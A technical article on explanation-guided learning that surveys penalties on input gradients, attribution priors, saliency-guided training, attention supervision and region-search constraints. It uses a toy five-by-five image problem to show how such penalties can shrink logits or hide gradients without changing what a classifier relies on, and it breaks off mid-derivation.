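# Hidden Side Effects of Training Models to Give Better Explanations

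## Training a model for its explanations as well as its answers

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods for training machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, to give both correct answers and explanations with some chosen property. For example, the explanation might have to involve few features or match the region of a scan that a radiologist marked. The training loss (the number that training is meant to lower) falls when the model's answers are right. These methods add a term to the loss, called an explanation-shaping penalty, which falls when an explanation computed from the model has the chosen property. Developers usually check the model's accuracy and its explanations after training. But answers and explanations come from the same weights, so the penalty can also change how confident the model is, how easily noise or an attacker can fool it, and how it represents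 its inputs internally.

### A classifier for five-by-five images

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduces a toy problem simple enough to illustrate all the vocabulary. Each image is a five-by-five grid of pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels are the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify the images perfectly by checking the corners (the corner rule), the top row (the top-row rule), or some mixture of the two.

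Every pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 75 numbers. It returns two raw scores, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ into probabilities:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1.$$

Logits of 2 and 0 give class 1 a probability of 88%. Adding 5 to both doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Doubling them to 4 and 0 keeps the predicted class the same but raises its probability to 98%. The typical size of these differences is the model's logit scale, and it largely determines how confident the model appears.

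The input gradient is a list of 75 numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which an output changes when that value changes slightly. (Training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights.) A large entry at a corner pixel means a small change of colour there would change the output a lot. The input gradient is one kind of attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. An attribution for an image is called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient version for image classifiers, which differentiates the score of one class with respect to the pixels and displays the result as a picture.

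A saliency map depends on which output one differentiates. If we add the same quantity to both logits, for example three times the brightness of the centre pixel, every probability on every image stays the same. But the gradient of $z_1$ now has a large entry at the centre, so the saliency map highlights a pixel with no influence on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that logit gradients can be changed this way with any added function and any number of classes. Gradients of the loss don't have this particular problem, since the shared term cancels.

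Between the pixels and the logits, each layer of the network computes a vector of activations, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer. The last step, called the readout, computes the logits as weighted sums of the final representation. Suppose that representation has two activations, $c$ for how well the corners match and $t$ for how much the top three pixels differ, and the readout computes $z_1 - z_2 = 2c$. Another network could store $c+t$ and $c-t$ instead and add them, which also gives $2c$, so the two networks give the same answer for every image but represent it differently.

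Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that this pattern is general at the final layer. Under standard technical conditions, networks with identical output scores have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, plus a constant shift if the readout has biases. This matters for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept from a representation. A probe that reads $t$ from the second coordinate of the original network would get $c-t$ from the other network, even though $t$ can still be recovered there. Both networks encode $t$ without using it.

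### The general objective

Nearly all the methods minimise a sum of this form, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}(\theta).$$

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, which for a classifier is usually cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 88% gives a loss of about 0.13. The explanation loss scores an attribution. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes the classical version, which measures disagreement between the attribution and a human rationale, meaning the words or image regions that a person marked as the reason for the label. Other penalties need no human target. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives these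 a separate term in the objective, which favours explanations with some generally desirable property. The attribution method used in the penalty is the guided attribution, and any other method applied to the same model is unguided.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much increase in task loss training will accept for a given reduction in explanation loss. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a change to the model that lowers the explanation loss by 1 reduces the total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.5. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sum from a constraint (minimise the task loss while keeping violations of a rule below some tolerance) and notes that a finite $\lambda$ need not enforce the constraint exactly. Some developers also change $\lambda$ during training. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation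 using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) starts it at zero, so that the network's explanations are meaningful before training begins to correct them.

At each training step, the software computes the prediction and the explanation, scores both, and adjusts the weights to lower the total. When the explanation is itself a gradient, this requires taking a derivative of a derivative to find how the input gradient would change if each weight changed. The network has no separate weights for explanations, so any adjustment that alters the saliency map may also alter the answers, the confidence and the representation.

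### Why developers use these penalties

The original motive was to remove shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the intended task. Ross and colleagues cite a model built to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma because those in the hospital records had received better care. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. Penalising the attribution to asthma might, and that requires only someone who knows the feature is suspect. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that relies on such an expert. Software selects the explanations most likely to expose a shortcut, the expert marks the parts of the input that the model should and should not use, and the penalty incorporates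 these corrections.

A second motive is to satisfy domain experts, who may distrust a correct answer that seems to rest on the wrong evidence. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends building domain knowledge into training, partly so that models focus on clinically relevant areas. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, do this with boxes that radiologists drew on chest X-rays. The boxes are coarse and include much healthy tissue, so the penalty encourages a saliency map to concentrate inside a box but not to fill it. The target can also come from theory. Talies and colleagues train a network to locate the tip of a crack in metal, using as the target map the stress field that fracture mechanics predicts around the tip.

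Other developers have no view about which features a model should use but want it to be easier to inspect. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise a model when a simple linear formula approximates it badly near a training example. Many explanation tools work by fitting such a formula, so they make smaller errors when the model is nearly linear locally. Plumb and colleagues distinguish between changing an explanation's quality, as they do, and changing its content, as Ross and colleagues do. In the toy problem, a quality penalty would accept either the corner rule or the top-row rule, provided the network behaves simply around each image, whereas a content penalty would favour one of the rules.

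### What the two losses leave open

Training on explanations can favour one rule over another because the task loss doesn't determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than independent equations, such as $x + y = 10$, which has infinitely many solutions. The corner rule and the top-row rule do equally well on such held-out data, and they give different predictions only on images unlike the training data, such as one with matching corners and a repeated colour in the top row. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses this idea to define how underspecified a problem is by the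 number of ways to fit the same data that give different predictions elsewhere.

Some shortcuts are not cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the surgical ink that doctors leave around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the photograph otherwise lacks, in which case the most accurate model on such photographs has to use it. A penalty against using the ink would then reduce accuracy on those photographs, unlike a penalty against the corner rule in the toy problem.

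It is tempting to think of the penalty as the missing equation. It does narrow the choice, but many weight settings reach the same low explanation loss too. Suppose an annotator marks the corners as irrelevant, and the penalty is the squared input gradient at the corner pixels. A network that uses the corner rule can get that number close to zero in several ways:

- It can switch to the top-row rule, which is what the annotator wanted.
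- It can shrink its logits. All the input gradients then shrink too, including those at the corners. This makes the network less confident and so costs some task loss, but a large $\lambda$ can outweigh the cost. Younesian and colleagues divide their penalty by the total gradient to rule out the extreme version, in which every gradient collapses to zero.
- It can move the gradient somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. If the penalty covers only the class 1 logit, a network with logits $c$ and $-c$ can subtract $c$ from both, giving $0$ and $-2c$. The class 1 saliency map goes blank, and every prediction stays the same.
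- It can turn its response to the corners into a step, flat around each real image and steep only in between. Gradients describe very small changes, so at the training images they vanish.

The same ambiguity exists inside the network. Fel and colleagues explain that a network can reduce a penalty on a concept either by no longer reading the concept from its representation or by no longer encoding it there. The two changes have very different consequences for anyone who later wants to monitor the concept with a probe.

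This doesn't show that training will reach the perverse solutions. Some may be hard to reach from an ordinary starting point, and the solution that training reaches depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and $\lambda$. But a developer can't determine from a low explanation loss which solution training reached.

### Plausibility, fidelity and reliance

Three properties need to be measured separately. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with a human rationale. Fidelity, often called "faithfulness", is how well an explanation agrees with what drives the model's output. Reliance is how much the output changes when a feature or concept changes. Reliance is a property of the model alone, so it exists even if nobody computes an explanation.

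To see them come apart, take a network that has made its corner response into a step. Let the difference between its logits be

$$z_1 - z_2 = 3S + 0.1T,$$

where $S$ is $+1$ if the corners match and $-1$ if they don't, with no slope at any real image, and $T$ rises gently from $-1$ to $+1$ as the top three pixels become more distinct. On a typical class 1 image the difference is 3.1, which means a 96% probability for class 1. The gradient of this difference is zero at the corners and non-zero along the top row, so the saliency map highlights exactly the pixels that the annotator wanted. Plausibility is as high as it could be.

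Recolouring one corner lowers the difference to $-2.9$ and the probability of class 1 to 5%. With the corner restored and the top three pixels made identical, the difference is 2.9 and the probability is still 95%. The network relies almost entirely on the corners, so the map has very low fidelity as an account of what drives its output. An ordinary corner-rule network whose map highlights the corners relies on them just as much, but its map has high fidelity and poor plausibility.

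Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. If the judge takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted features and measuring how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Reliance on a shortcut is easier to define when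 the experimenter controls the images. Dembinsky and colleagues define it by comparing a model's accuracy on images that contain only the object with its accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a difference from a matched baseline in a property that the penalty was not meant to change. The matched baseline is a model with the same architecture, data and training schedule but no explanation-shaping penalty, which usually means $\lambda = 0$. Without it, a developer who finds a guided model overconfident can't tell whether the penalty caused this, since the unguided model might have been overconfident too. The comparison also has to cover several random seeds on each side, because in an underspecified problem, two runs that differ only in their seed can behave differently on unusual inputs.

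Differences from the baseline then fall into three groups. If the annotator marks the corners as irrelevant and the network comes to rely on the top row instead, that is the intended change. If its output also becomes steadier under random pixel noise, which the training did not aim for, that is a beneficial side effect. If it now assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 99% of the time, that is a harmful side effect, a failure of calibration. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and researchers often summarise it as expected calibration error.

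Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the developer set out to do. Ross and colleagues note that marking every pixel as irrelevant turns their penalty into a general pressure towards small gradients, which can help a model generalise. The resulting flatter response is intended if the developer wanted that pressure, but a side effect if they only meant to stop the network from using the corners. The same applies to lost accuracy. A skin-lesion model that stops using surgical ink will probably do worse on photographs that contain ink, but that loss is part of the intended change if the model will be used only on photographs without ink.

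## The penalties: gradients, attributions and attention

The table lists the main forms of the explanation loss, each of which leaves different parts of a model free to change. The last row is an alternative approach that uses human rationales to alter the training data and does not score explanations.

| Approach | What training scores | Needs a human rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Size of the input gradient, everywhere or inside a mask | Only for the masked version |
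| Attribution prior | A chosen property of an attribution, such as sparsity | Usually not |
| Saliency-guided training | Change in output when low-gradient features are replaced | No |
| Attention supervision | Distance between attention weights and a target | Yes |
| Region-search constraint | How strongly selected image regions support the prediction | In some versions |
| Altered training data | Predictions on inputs with parts removed or changed | Yes |

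### Penalties on input gradients

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the oldest of these penalties in 1992 and called it double backpropagation. The aim is that a small change to an input should barely change the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write it for cross-entropy as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n \Big( H_n + \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_{x_n} H_n \rVert^2 \Big),$$

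where $H_n$ is the cross-entropy on example $n$ and $\nabla_{x_n} H_n$ is its input gradient. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network, and this method runs it twice. The first run works back from the loss to the pixels. The software squares and adds the results, then runs backpropagation again through that whole calculation to find how each weight affects the total. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the loss becomes flatter around the training examples.

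Ross and colleagues made the penalty selective. Their explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an annotator marked input value $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Examples without annotations add nothing to it. The alternative would have been to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, but even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows the right size in advance. On the five-by-five images, switching the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule took annotations on about 1,000 images. Fifty were enough if every batch of training examples included some of them.

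Ross and colleagues also use the penalty to find alternative rules without an annotator. They train a network normally, mark as irrelevant every input value whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest, and train a new network with the penalty applied to those values. On the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, penalized for using either, did no better than guessing.

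The two formulas use gradients of different outputs, so their penalties are weakest on different examples. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct one and $g$ the input gradient of the logit difference. The gradient of the cross-entropy has size $(1-p)\lVert g \rVert$, so double backpropagation has little effect on examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities has size $|1-2p|\,\lVert g \rVert$, which is zero when the model is undecided ($p = 1/2$).

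Both penalties also fall if all the gradients shrink together. Some recent versions remove this escape by normalising the map. Dembinsky and colleagues, who still use the plain gradient as the guided attribution in their 2026 experiments, take its absolute values, add them over the colour channels and divide by the total to get a map $\xi$ that sums to 1. With $E$ as the mask of the object, they test two losses:

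$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}} = \lVert \xi \odot (1-E) \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(\xi, E).$$

The first loss, Invariance, is the share of the map that lies outside the object, so a share of 30% gives a loss of 0.3 whatever the size of the logits. Alignment is stricter, because the cosine reaches 1 only when the map covers the whole object evenly. A network that correctly identifies a shoe from its heel would have a low Invariance loss but a substantial Alignment loss.

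Differentiating a gradient takes a lot of time and memory. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both for one training pass through the ImageNet photographs, using a mid-sized vision model on a single A100 processor. Ordinary training took 2.6 hours and 33.7 GB of memory. An earlier method called CGC, which keeps gradient-based maps consistent and needs second derivatives, took 5.4 hours and 64.2 GB.

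A gradient penalty constrains a model only around its training inputs, so the model can behave differently elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show this with points on a plane, where only horizontal position should affect a point's class. When they penalised the vertical gradient, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so moving a point far enough up or down could still change its class. Straightening the boundary required a strong extra penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the whole model smoother and can reduce accuracy.

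They also prove a version of this for Gaussian-process regression, a method that infers a smooth function from data points. Even if the function has zero slope in the irrelevant direction at every training point, a shift in that direction can change its value, and their lower bound on the change grows as the assumed functions become less smooth. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though the experiment on the plane used one. For the same reason, constraining the slope at the training points doesn't constrain other attribution methods. Occlusion, for example, measures how the output changes when a whole patch of the image is removed, which the slope at the original image may not predict.

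### Attribution priors

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, generalised the idea. Their explanation loss is $\Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$, where $\Phi$ can be any differentiable attribution method and $\Omega$ any differentiable function of its scores. They call $\Omega$ an attribution prior, since it expresses a belief about what the attributions should look like before training starts. A developer no longer has to give a target for any single feature. Their three examples are:

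- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions. The penalty adds up $|\phi_{i+1,j}-\phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}|$ over the image, where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$.
- **Agreement between related features.** For genes, the penalty is $\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$, where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between genes $i$ and $j$, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average absolute attribution of gene $i$ over the dataset.
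- **Sparsity.** A few features should receive nearly all the attribution. The penalty is $-2G(\bar\phi)$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes.

The penalties respond differently to the scale of the attributions. Halving every attribution leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, but it halves the smoothness penalty and divides the gene penalty by four. A network can therefore reduce the smoothness or gene penalty just by producing smaller outputs.

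The choice of $\Phi$ matters too, because plain gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. One example is the step-shaped response to the corners in the toy network whose logit difference was $3S + 0.1T$. An older method called integrated gradients avoids the problem by comparing the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ and adding up the gradient along the straight line between them:

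$$\text{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Suppose $x$ is a class 1 image with $S = T = 1$ and the reference is a class 2 image with $S = T = -1$. The output rises by 6.2 along the line. The corners account for 6 of this and the top row for 0.2, so a penalty on corner attributions would now be large.

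Integrated gradients needs a reference, and the choice is awkward. With an all-black reference image, black pixels always get zero attribution, since $x_i - x'_i = 0$. Erion and colleagues instead average over references $x'$ drawn from the training data $D$, with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and call the result expected gradients:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

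At each training step, the software pairs every image with another from the same batch, blends the two in a random proportion, computes the gradient at the blend and multiplies it by the difference between the images. It then applies $\Omega$ to the result and updates the weights. One blend per image is enough in practice, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient computation per step, whereas integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 computations. Erion and colleagues cite a report of training that took up to 30 times longer with integrated gradients. However, the single-blend estimate is noisy when the response is steep. If the corner step occupies 1% of the line between two images, 99 blends in 100 will miss it.

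Erion and colleagues tested whether the better attribution improves results by using data from leukaemia patients to predict how a patient's cancer cells respond to a drug from the activity of their genes. The gene penalty improved predictions when it acted on expected gradients. It did not significantly improve them when it acted on plain gradients, or when a random network replaced the real gene network, so the benefit apparently came from the biology and not just from having an extra penalty. The smoothness prior lowered accuracy from 93% to 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They had accepted values of $\lambda$ that brought accuracy as much as 10% below the baseline, but stricter limits on the drop in accuracy also gave some benefit.

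A related penalty targets the stability of explanations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, were responding to attacks that change a saliency map drastically while leaving the prediction alone. For each example they minimise

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\lVert \text{IG}^{\ell}(x, x') \big\rVert_1,$$

where $N(x,\varepsilon)$ contains all inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\text{IG}^{\ell}$ attributes the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ to the input features. Each training step begins with an attack, which searches for the nearby $x'$ that makes the attribution term large. The software then holds $x'$ fixed and updates the weights.

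The absolute values inside the norm prevent cancellation. If a perturbation raises the loss by 5 through one pixel and lowers it by 5 through another, the loss stays the same but the norm is 10. The objective contains two older methods as special cases. Replacing the norm with a plain sum and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives standard adversarial training, in which the model trains on the worst nearby input. Approximating the integral by its first term gives double backpropagation.

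The attribution term was hard to optimise. On handwritten digits, it stayed between 10 and 20 while the task loss settled near 1. Training also became less stable in deeper networks, and Chen and colleagues suspect the second derivatives are the cause. But explanations became steadier. On flower photographs, the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after an attack rose from 8% to about 65%.

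Attribution priors do little to determine which evidence a model uses, since a sparse or stable explanation can still highlight a shortcut. Expected gradients covers the straight lines between training images, and the robust version covers a small neighbourhood of each image, so neither constrains the model much on unusual inputs outside those regions. None of these penalties determines how the hidden layers represent the features.

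### Saliency-guided training

Saliency maps often contain scattered bright pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), reduce this noise without annotations. For each batch, their procedure does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input $X$, and rank the features by it.
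2. Replace the $k$ lowest-ranked features to make a masked input $\tilde{X}$. In an image, random values take their place. In a sentence, each low-ranked word becomes a copy of the preceding high-ranked one, which keeps the length the same.
3. Run the network on both inputs and update the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde{X})\big).$$

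$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. If a two-class network gives 90% to "cat" on the full photograph and 60% on the masked one, the KL divergence between the two outputs is about 0.23. Training reduces the divergence by making the output depend less on the features that already had low gradients. Gradient descent doesn't differentiate the ranking, so the method avoids second derivatives.

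The method is still slow. On CIFAR-10, Ismail and colleagues report 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes at 24 seconds each for ordinary training. That is about 2.6 hours instead of 47 minutes. Memory use also roughly doubles because the software stores both versions of the batch.

This training can entrench a shortcut because the network's own gradients determine the mask. If a network has started to use the corner rule, the corner pixels have high gradients and stay in place, while random colours replace the top row. The network then learns to ignore the top row more thoroughly. The saliency map becomes cleaner and may describe the model more accurately, but the model is using the wrong evidence. The training also only partly constrains the output scale, since two nearly uniform predictions have a low KL divergence whatever the inputs contain.

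### Attention supervision

Most current language models are transformers, whose attention weights resemble an explanation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and updates each token's representation with a weighted average of information from the others. The weights in this average are the attention weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights.

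*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train attention towards human rationales in BERT, an older transformer that researchers still use to classify text. BERT adds a special token whose final representation goes to the classifier, and most methods supervise the attention from this token to the words. Some studies supervise every head in every layer, some a few heads per layer, and others only the last layer.

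The next step is to turn the rationale into a distribution. Suppose a reviewer writes "I hate this movie" and an annotator marks "hate". The annotation is $(0,1,0,0)$, which already adds up to 1. If the annotator marks more than one word, a developer can divide each entry by the number of marks. Developers also commonly apply softmax to the zeros and ones, which gives "hate" a target of 0.475 and each other word 0.175. Even a perfect match would then put more than half the attention outside the rationale. For long texts the softmax target is almost flat. If an annotator marks 10 tokens out of 300, those 10 together get less than 9% of the attention.

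Training then penalises the distance between the model's attention $a$ and the target $h$. Herrewijnen and colleagues compare several measures:

- mean squared error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (a_t-h_t)^2$;
- mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t |a_t-h_t|$;
- KL divergence between the two distributions;
- order loss, which pushes every marked token above every unmarked one;
- attention mass, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \notin R} a_t$, which adds up the attention outside the rationale $R$.

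These losses are not interchangeable. If the model spreads its attention equally over the four words, the softmax target gives a squared error of 0.017, an absolute error of 0.11 and a KL divergence of 0.12. The attention mass loss is 0.19, and it reaches zero only when all the attention is on "hate". The same $\lambda$ therefore puts very different pressure on the model under different losses, yet several of the studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues review set it to 1. Herrewijnen and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead, and add a control that uses randomly chosen tokens as the target, usually from outside the rationale. If random targets help as much as human ones, the content of the rationale can't be the reason for the improvement.

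Attention supervision should add little computation, because the model already calculates the attention weights and the penalty needs only first derivatives. It doesn't constrain the unsupervised heads and layers, or anything the model does to the information after attention has weighted it. A gradient or occlusion map can therefore stay the same while the attention pattern moves to the marked words. The penalty also doesn't directly limit the size of the logits or control attention on texts unlike those in the training set.

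### Constraints on searched image regions

Two methods from 2026 replace the gradient with a search for the parts of an image that are enough to support the prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide each image into 50 regions. A set of regions $S$ gets the score

$$F(S) = p(y \mid x_S) + \big[1 - p(y \mid x_{\setminus S})\big],$$

where $x_S$ shows only those regions and $x_{\setminus S}$ shows everything else. The score is high when the regions are sufficient for the correct class $y$ and the rest of the image is not. The search repeatedly adds the most useful region, and stops once the selected ones alone give more than 80% confidence or there are ten of them.

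Training then compares the selected regions with a human mask or box. If the top region lies mostly outside it, the deviation loss adds that region's own score, $F(\{v_1\})$. For each later region outside the mask, the redundancy loss adds the amount by which that region raised the score. For example, suppose the top region in a photograph of a duck is a patch of water. If the model gives "duck" a probability of 60% from the water alone and 50% from the picture without it, the deviation loss is $0.6 + (1 - 0.5) = 1.1$. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by lowering the first probability or raising the second. Unlike a uniform penalty on the background, this loss has no effect on background regions that contribute nothing.

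The software holds the selected regions fixed and differentiates only the probabilities, so it needs no second derivatives. To save time, it applies the losses on every tenth step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. The method also works on a multimodal model that taps buttons in Android apps. For that model, the target button's box is the rationale, and the probabilities of the correct output tokens replace the class probability.

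Jiao and colleagues use a similar search without human annotations. They first search the original image and record the regions in order. They then flip or otherwise transform the image and require the corresponding regions to come out on top in the same order. At each step $i$, with $q_i(r)$ as the score after adding region $r$, the ranking loss averages

$$\max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

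over the competing regions $r$, so the target region $r_i^*$ has to win by a margin $\delta$. A second term requires the full list of regions to give enough confidence on the transformed image. With only 16 regions per image and one penalised step in 20, an ImageNet pass took 5.4 hours, the same as CGC, but used only 38.9 GB of memory.

These penalties constrain only what the search tests. Blanking out regions produces strange images, and a model may respond to them differently than to natural ones. In the method with human masks, the penalty also would not apply to a model that was less than 75% confident. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, the improvement carried over only partly to other attribution methods. On the smaller of two models, the share of images on which the map pointed at the object rose from 82% to 89% with their own search, but went from 87% to 86% with a gradient-based method.

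### Using the rationale to change the training data

A developer with a set of human rationales doesn't have to penalise an explanation. They can show the model altered inputs and train it with an ordinary prediction loss. Dembinsky and colleagues test two such objectives alongside Invariance and Alignment, all four taken from an earlier method called VisFIS:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_e), y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Unc}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_u)\,\Vert\,\text{Uniform}\big).$$

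Here CE is cross-entropy, $x_e$ is the image with everything outside the object replaced by an average colour, and $x_u$ is the image with the object covered. Sufficiency trains the model to recognise the object without its background, and Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the object is covered. The cover is a circle because an object-shaped one would reveal the class.

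The step-shaped network shows why this differs from an attribution loss. A gradient penalty on its corners is already zero. But painting all four corners of a class 2 image grey makes them match, so the logit difference becomes $3 - 0.1 = 2.9$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of only 5%. The cross-entropy is then about 3, which strongly pushes training to change the rule. This loss doesn't use attributions, so the model can't reduce it by changing only its saliency map.

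Heo and colleagues developed this approach into a robustness problem. With $m$ marking the irrelevant features, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big),$$

so the model has to be right under the worst change to the marked features, up to size $\kappa$. Finding the exact worst case is usually impractical. One approximation averages over random noise, and another searches for a bad perturbation by following the gradient. A third, interval bound propagation, calculates guaranteed limits on the outputs over the whole permitted range, but it only suits small networks.

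Perturbation has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features, each equal to the label, and one relevant feature, equal to the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, that weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant features but only 0.1 for ninety, where the model still relies mostly on the irrelevant features. Adding a gradient penalty helped in their experiments, and the combination reduced the error rate by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method.

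Ross and colleagues preferred gradient penalties partly because changing the data requires someone to decide what a realistic change looks like, and partly because human masks can be imprecise. Recent work tries to manage the imprecision of masks. *CAMEO* (2026), a method for diagnosing skin conditions, replaces the area outside the lesion and uses the stability of the model's explanation to decide how strongly to alter each image. It uses attributions to prepare the data and needs no explanation loss.

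Which of the two approaches does better depends on the test. Chen and colleagues gave their region-search method and two data-altering controls the same masks. On ordinary validation images, average accuracy over six combinations of model and dataset was 68.6% for region search, 67.6% for removing backgrounds at random and 67.4% for swapping in backgrounds from other images. Each of the three was best on at least one combination. When Dembinsky and colleagues tested models on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, training on the object alone was more reliable than either attribution loss, as long as the shortcut lay outside the object.

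Altering the data doesn't constrain the explanation, so a model that now uses the right evidence may still produce an untidy saliency map. It also can't separate a shortcut from the object if the two share the same pixels, as when a colour tint covers the whole image. And the model learns to handle one kind of replacement, such as a flat average colour, which is little evidence of how it will respond to backgrounds it hasn't seen.

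## How a penalty on gradients changes the size of the logits

Training can lower a loss on altered images only by changing the model's predictions. A loss on gradients is easier to lower, because gradients have an overall size as well as a pattern, and training can change the size by changing the scale of the logits.

### Smaller logits have smaller gradients

If a network multiplies all its logits by a constant $c$, their gradients change by the same factor:

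$$\nabla_x (c\,z_k) = c\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change the predicted class. It also doesn't change the pattern of the saliency map, because every pixel's score changes in proportion. But a penalty on the squared gradient changes by a factor of $c^2$, so halving the logits cuts the penalty to a quarter, whether or not the map highlights the right pixels. Display software usually rescales each map, so the maps would look the same to a person.

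Training can do this in a single layer by shrinking the readout weights. Only the task loss resists, because smaller logits mean less confident answers. To see where the two balance, take a two-class problem in which the second logit is always 0 and the first is $a\cdot m$. Here $m = w\cdot x$ is the input's position along a unit vector $w$, and $a$ is the logit scale. The model predicts class 1 when $m$ is positive. The gradient of the first logit is $a\,w$, which has length $a$ everywhere. For an input with $m=1$ and label 1, the total loss is

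$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \lambda a^2.$$

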